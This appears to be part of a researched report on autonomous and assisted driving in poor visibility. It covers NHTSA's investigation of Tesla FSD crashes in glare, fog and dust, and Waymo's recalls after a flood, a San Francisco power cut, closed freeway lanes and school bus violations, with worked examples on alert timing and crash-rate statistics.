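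The coordinate questions may also underestimate what the models can do. Many drivers who can stop safely behind a lorry couldn't say whether it was 20 or 25 metres away. A pretrained model might similarly hold information about distance that its decoder can use but its written answers don't reveal. The occlusion studies measured how people steered, which is closer to testing a model's planned path than to asking it for coordinates.

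Wagner and colleagues collected human explanations for their recordings from driving researchers, who answered in English, Spanish or Chinese. But the team told these experts what the car was about to do and asked them to explain it, for example why it would steer slightly to the right. The experts were therefore unlikely to give explanations that contradicted the driving, so there is no human figure to compare with Alpamayo 2's 14%.

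## What has happened on public roads in poor visibility?

Experiments such as the street tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues can show that a policy fails in mud or glare, but not how commercial systems perform in everyday use. Regulators' files and companies' reports of what went wrong provide some evidence of that. A particularly detailed file covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised, camera-only system.

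### The Tesla investigation

Companies have to report certain crashes involving driver assistance to the US regulator NHTSA. Four of these reports led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each of the four Teslas crashed with FSD on after entering an area of poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

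On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then NHTSA had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, and the case covered about 3.2 million cars, including newer models.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) presents the agency's findings up to that point. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

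Losing track of a vehicle is a different failure from never detecting it. If the cameras detected the vehicle before the glare began, a system that kept a record of it could have continued slowing down. In fog that hid the vehicle from the start, only a lower speed or another sensor could have helped. NHTSA doesn't say how many of the crashes involved each failure.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. It reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash happened, and started work on an update to the detection system the next day.

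Tesla found in its own analysis that this update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. That could mean an earlier warning rather than no crash, and it implies that the update would not have helped in the other six. In its summary of the new stage, published the same day under the same title, NHTSA expressed concern about both the original software and the update. The agency didn't yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

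### How early an alert has to come

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter that contains 24 questions and lists the company's public statements about FSD. In one question, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise fog, glare or dust once it comes into view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or steers in the meantime.

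Small differences in these times can determine whether a car stops before a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and glare hides a stopped vehicle 180 metres ahead from its camera. If the system alerts the driver at once and the driver takes two seconds to react, the car has 120 metres left and needs 90 to stop. If the system takes two seconds to recognise the glare and issue the alert, only 60 metres are left when the driver brakes, and the car hits the vehicle at about 17 m/s (62 km/h).

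NHTSA asks for the alarm threshold of two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", along with counts of each one's correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct non-alarms. From these counts, the agency could work out what share of bad views the software misses and what share of its alarms are false. A single accuracy figure would not show either, because software that never raised an alarm would still be right nearly all the time.

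NHTSA also asks about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. Tesla has a good reason to reduce them, because when poor visibility is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. But the usual method, raising the alarm threshold, also delays correct alarms. If a monitor's score rises by 0.1 per second as a car drives into thickening fog, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 delays the alarm by two seconds, which is enough to keep the car in the example above from stopping in time.

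In 2024, Tesla also changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and requested any tests of whether drivers still notice the alert and respond.

A milder message might make sense if the old one often sounded for no reason. But drivers will notice a silent yellow message only if they look at the screen, and drivers looking at the screen or a phone instead of the road most need a sound. Tesla may have evidence on whether the benefit of fewer needless alarms outweighs the risk of missed warnings, but none appears to be public.

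### Photon counting and Tesla's other claims

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars and software versions that use it.

The name suggests that the driving network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed image. If so, it could plausibly help. For example, if a sensor measures brightness from 0 to 4,095 and processing turns every reading above 2,000 into pure white, a pedestrian's coat at 3,000 and a wall at 2,600 would look identical in the processed image but differ in the raw readings. Raw readings would not help if the sun saturated the sensor itself.

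Fog and dust hide objects differently from glare, so they would remain a problem even if glare were eliminated. NHTSA therefore asks Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

The letter also cites Tesla's advertising. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a post said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed either statement might not realise that fog is a reason to take over.

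Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek expects the document to show that radar detects things cameras miss, but acknowledges that it doesn't know what the document contains. The title alone is weak evidence of its contents.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and reducing false alarms. The original deadline still applied to the questions on the two failsafe programs and the colour of the alert. Tesla's answers don't appear to be public. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash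 on 13 October, describes the investigation as ongoing.

### How much the crashes prove

NHTSA has raised concerns but has not found that FSD has a defect. The letter calls the problem an "alleged defect" throughout.

In all nine incidents, a human driver was also supposed to be supervising. Some may have had a clear view but failed to look, while others may have been blinded by the same sun or fog as the cameras. NHTSA suspects that the drivers may not have known that FSD was performing poorly, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

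The October crash shows how badly supervision can fail, although poor visibility may have had nothing to do with it. Just before midnight, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on. A sleeping driver can't respond to an on-screen alert in time to take control. Investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was on.

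The nine incidents also can't provide a crash rate, because NHTSA doesn't know how far cars have driven with FSD in fog, glare or dust, and nine may not be the full number of crashes. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD on. NHTSA opened a separate audit with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) because Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened.

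The July letter asks for monthly mileage with FSD, with Tesla's simpler assistance systems and with manual driving, but not for a breakdown by weather. The answer could show the overall crash rate per mile with FSD, but not the rate in fog. Human drivers also crash more in some poor-visibility conditions, so a fair comparison would need their crash rate in fog too.

The investigation covers only some of the conditions that can impair a camera. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as a condition the vehicle cannot clear, such as dust in the air or a bright light. It treats ordinary rain and darkness as conditions that wipers and headlights may deal with. Mud on a side camera doesn't clearly fit this definition, but the agency asks about a December 2024 update that improved how FSD cleans its cameras and handles blocked ones.

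### A flooded road in San Antonio

Driverless cars have no supervising driver who could intervene or be blamed. In several of Waymo's recent incidents, the car apparently could detect the problem but still responded badly.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

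The car recognised the water, so its sensors worked at least in part. The main fault seems to be the decision to continue. The recall report leaves the cause field blank. The car may have misjudged the depth, or it may have judged the depth correctly and its planner accepted too much risk.

Slowing down helps in fog because it shortens the distance the car needs to stop. It helps much less in a flood, where the danger depends mainly on the depth and speed of the water. A car that enters a metre of moving water at walking pace can still float away. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop for a flooded lane.

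Waymo recalled all 3,791 affected driving systems. It owns the cars, so no customer had to bring one in. On the day of the incident, it applied a temporary remedy that used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads likely to flood. The remedy didn't improve how the cars assessed water, and engineers continued to work on a permanent fix.

This resembles a person deciding to stay at home in a storm. It can work well when the danger is predictable. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day. But a burst water main can flood a road in dry weather, and the car would still have to recognise by itself that it should stop.

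### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

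Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, so some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

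A queue can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If assistants can handle ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 11 minutes. At these invented rates, a service that had worked well all afternoon could fail within an hour. Waiting cars also slow the traffic around them.

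During those eleven hours, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area, an average of nearly two per car. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the other 60 or so cases. Waymo points out that some of the stops were in ordinary traffic jams rather than at dark signals. The total therefore overstates how often the backlog stranded a car, but the filing doesn't show by how much.

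City officials described more serious effects. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a city supervisor showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind stalled Waymo cars. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

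Waymo gave a lower estimate of the disruption to emergency services. In its filing, the company said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo also told the commission of a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a stopped car that nobody moves by hand can still delay a fire engine.

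Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). The evidence largely supports him. The cars recognised the dark signals and had a reasonable rule for handling them, but their fallback relied on a limited number of people, and many cars needed those people at once.

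The driving software was partly to blame, though. A person who has passed three dark signals realises that the power is out and expects the fourth to be dark as well. Waymo's cars evidently lacked some of this context, because one of the company's remedies is to send them information about regional power outages so that they send fewer requests for help. Another remedy alerts staff as soon as requests about dark signals start to rise, which should let Waymo take cars off the road earlier.

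These changes deal with power cuts, but a storm, an earthquake or a mobile network failure could still cause many cars to need help at once, for reasons the new software doesn't recognise.

### Closed lanes, school buses and a hidden officer

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a 2026 recall after several cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo resumed freeway service that summer. In November, California banned its cars from the state's freeways, and according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, officials called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three times, a Waymo car had entered a closed construction zone in Burlingame.

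Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US and filed a second recall for closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events. The published accounts don't establish whether the cars failed to detect the cones and signs or detected them and drove on.

The school bus cases point more clearly to a problem with the car's decision. US drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped and then drove past, much as the car in San Antonio slowed for the flood and carried on. Waymo issued a software fix in late 2025, but most of the violations NHTSA is now reviewing happened after the company said every car had it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026, so later changes may have worked.

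These cases show the risk of addressing rare situations one at a time. Waymo knew about both problems, had recalled its cars for them and had plenty of relevant recordings, yet the first remedy for each was not enough.

Another recall directly involves a blocked view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision after a Waymo car followed directions from an officer, who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November 2026.

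A human driver in this position would usually remember the officer's last signal but know that it might have changed. It's unclear from the brief public description whether the car forgot the signal or followed it for too long. A longer memory would help with the first error but make the second worse.

Tesla's driverless service in Austin has a problem more directly related to its sensors. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's report *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı* quotes Musk as saying that the biggest obstacle to driving at night is detecting animals that barely stand out in weak light, such as a small dark cat on grey asphalt. Lidar could help because it can detect a raised shape even when the animal's colour matches the road.

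### Crash rates and the weather

Tesla says cars using FSD on European roads were 4.1 times less likely to crash than cars driven manually, over 100 million kilometres. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) reports this figure without breaking it down by weather. Waymo also says it outperforms comparable human drivers overall.

An overall crash rate can hide a serious weakness in fog or glare. Suppose that poor visibility accounts for 1% of driving, and that people crash twice as often per kilometre in it as in good conditions. A system could crash five times as often as people in poor visibility and still be 4.1 times safer than people overall, as long as it was nearly seven times safer the rest of the time.

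Drivers' choices also affect Tesla's comparison. A driver who trusts FSD on a clear motorway may switch it off in fog, so the difficult kilometres count as manual driving. If the driver takes over just before a crash, whether the crash counts against FSD depends on how recently FSD was on. NHTSA's letter sets the limit at 15 seconds before impact, which would also include crashes in which FSD disengaged at the last moment.
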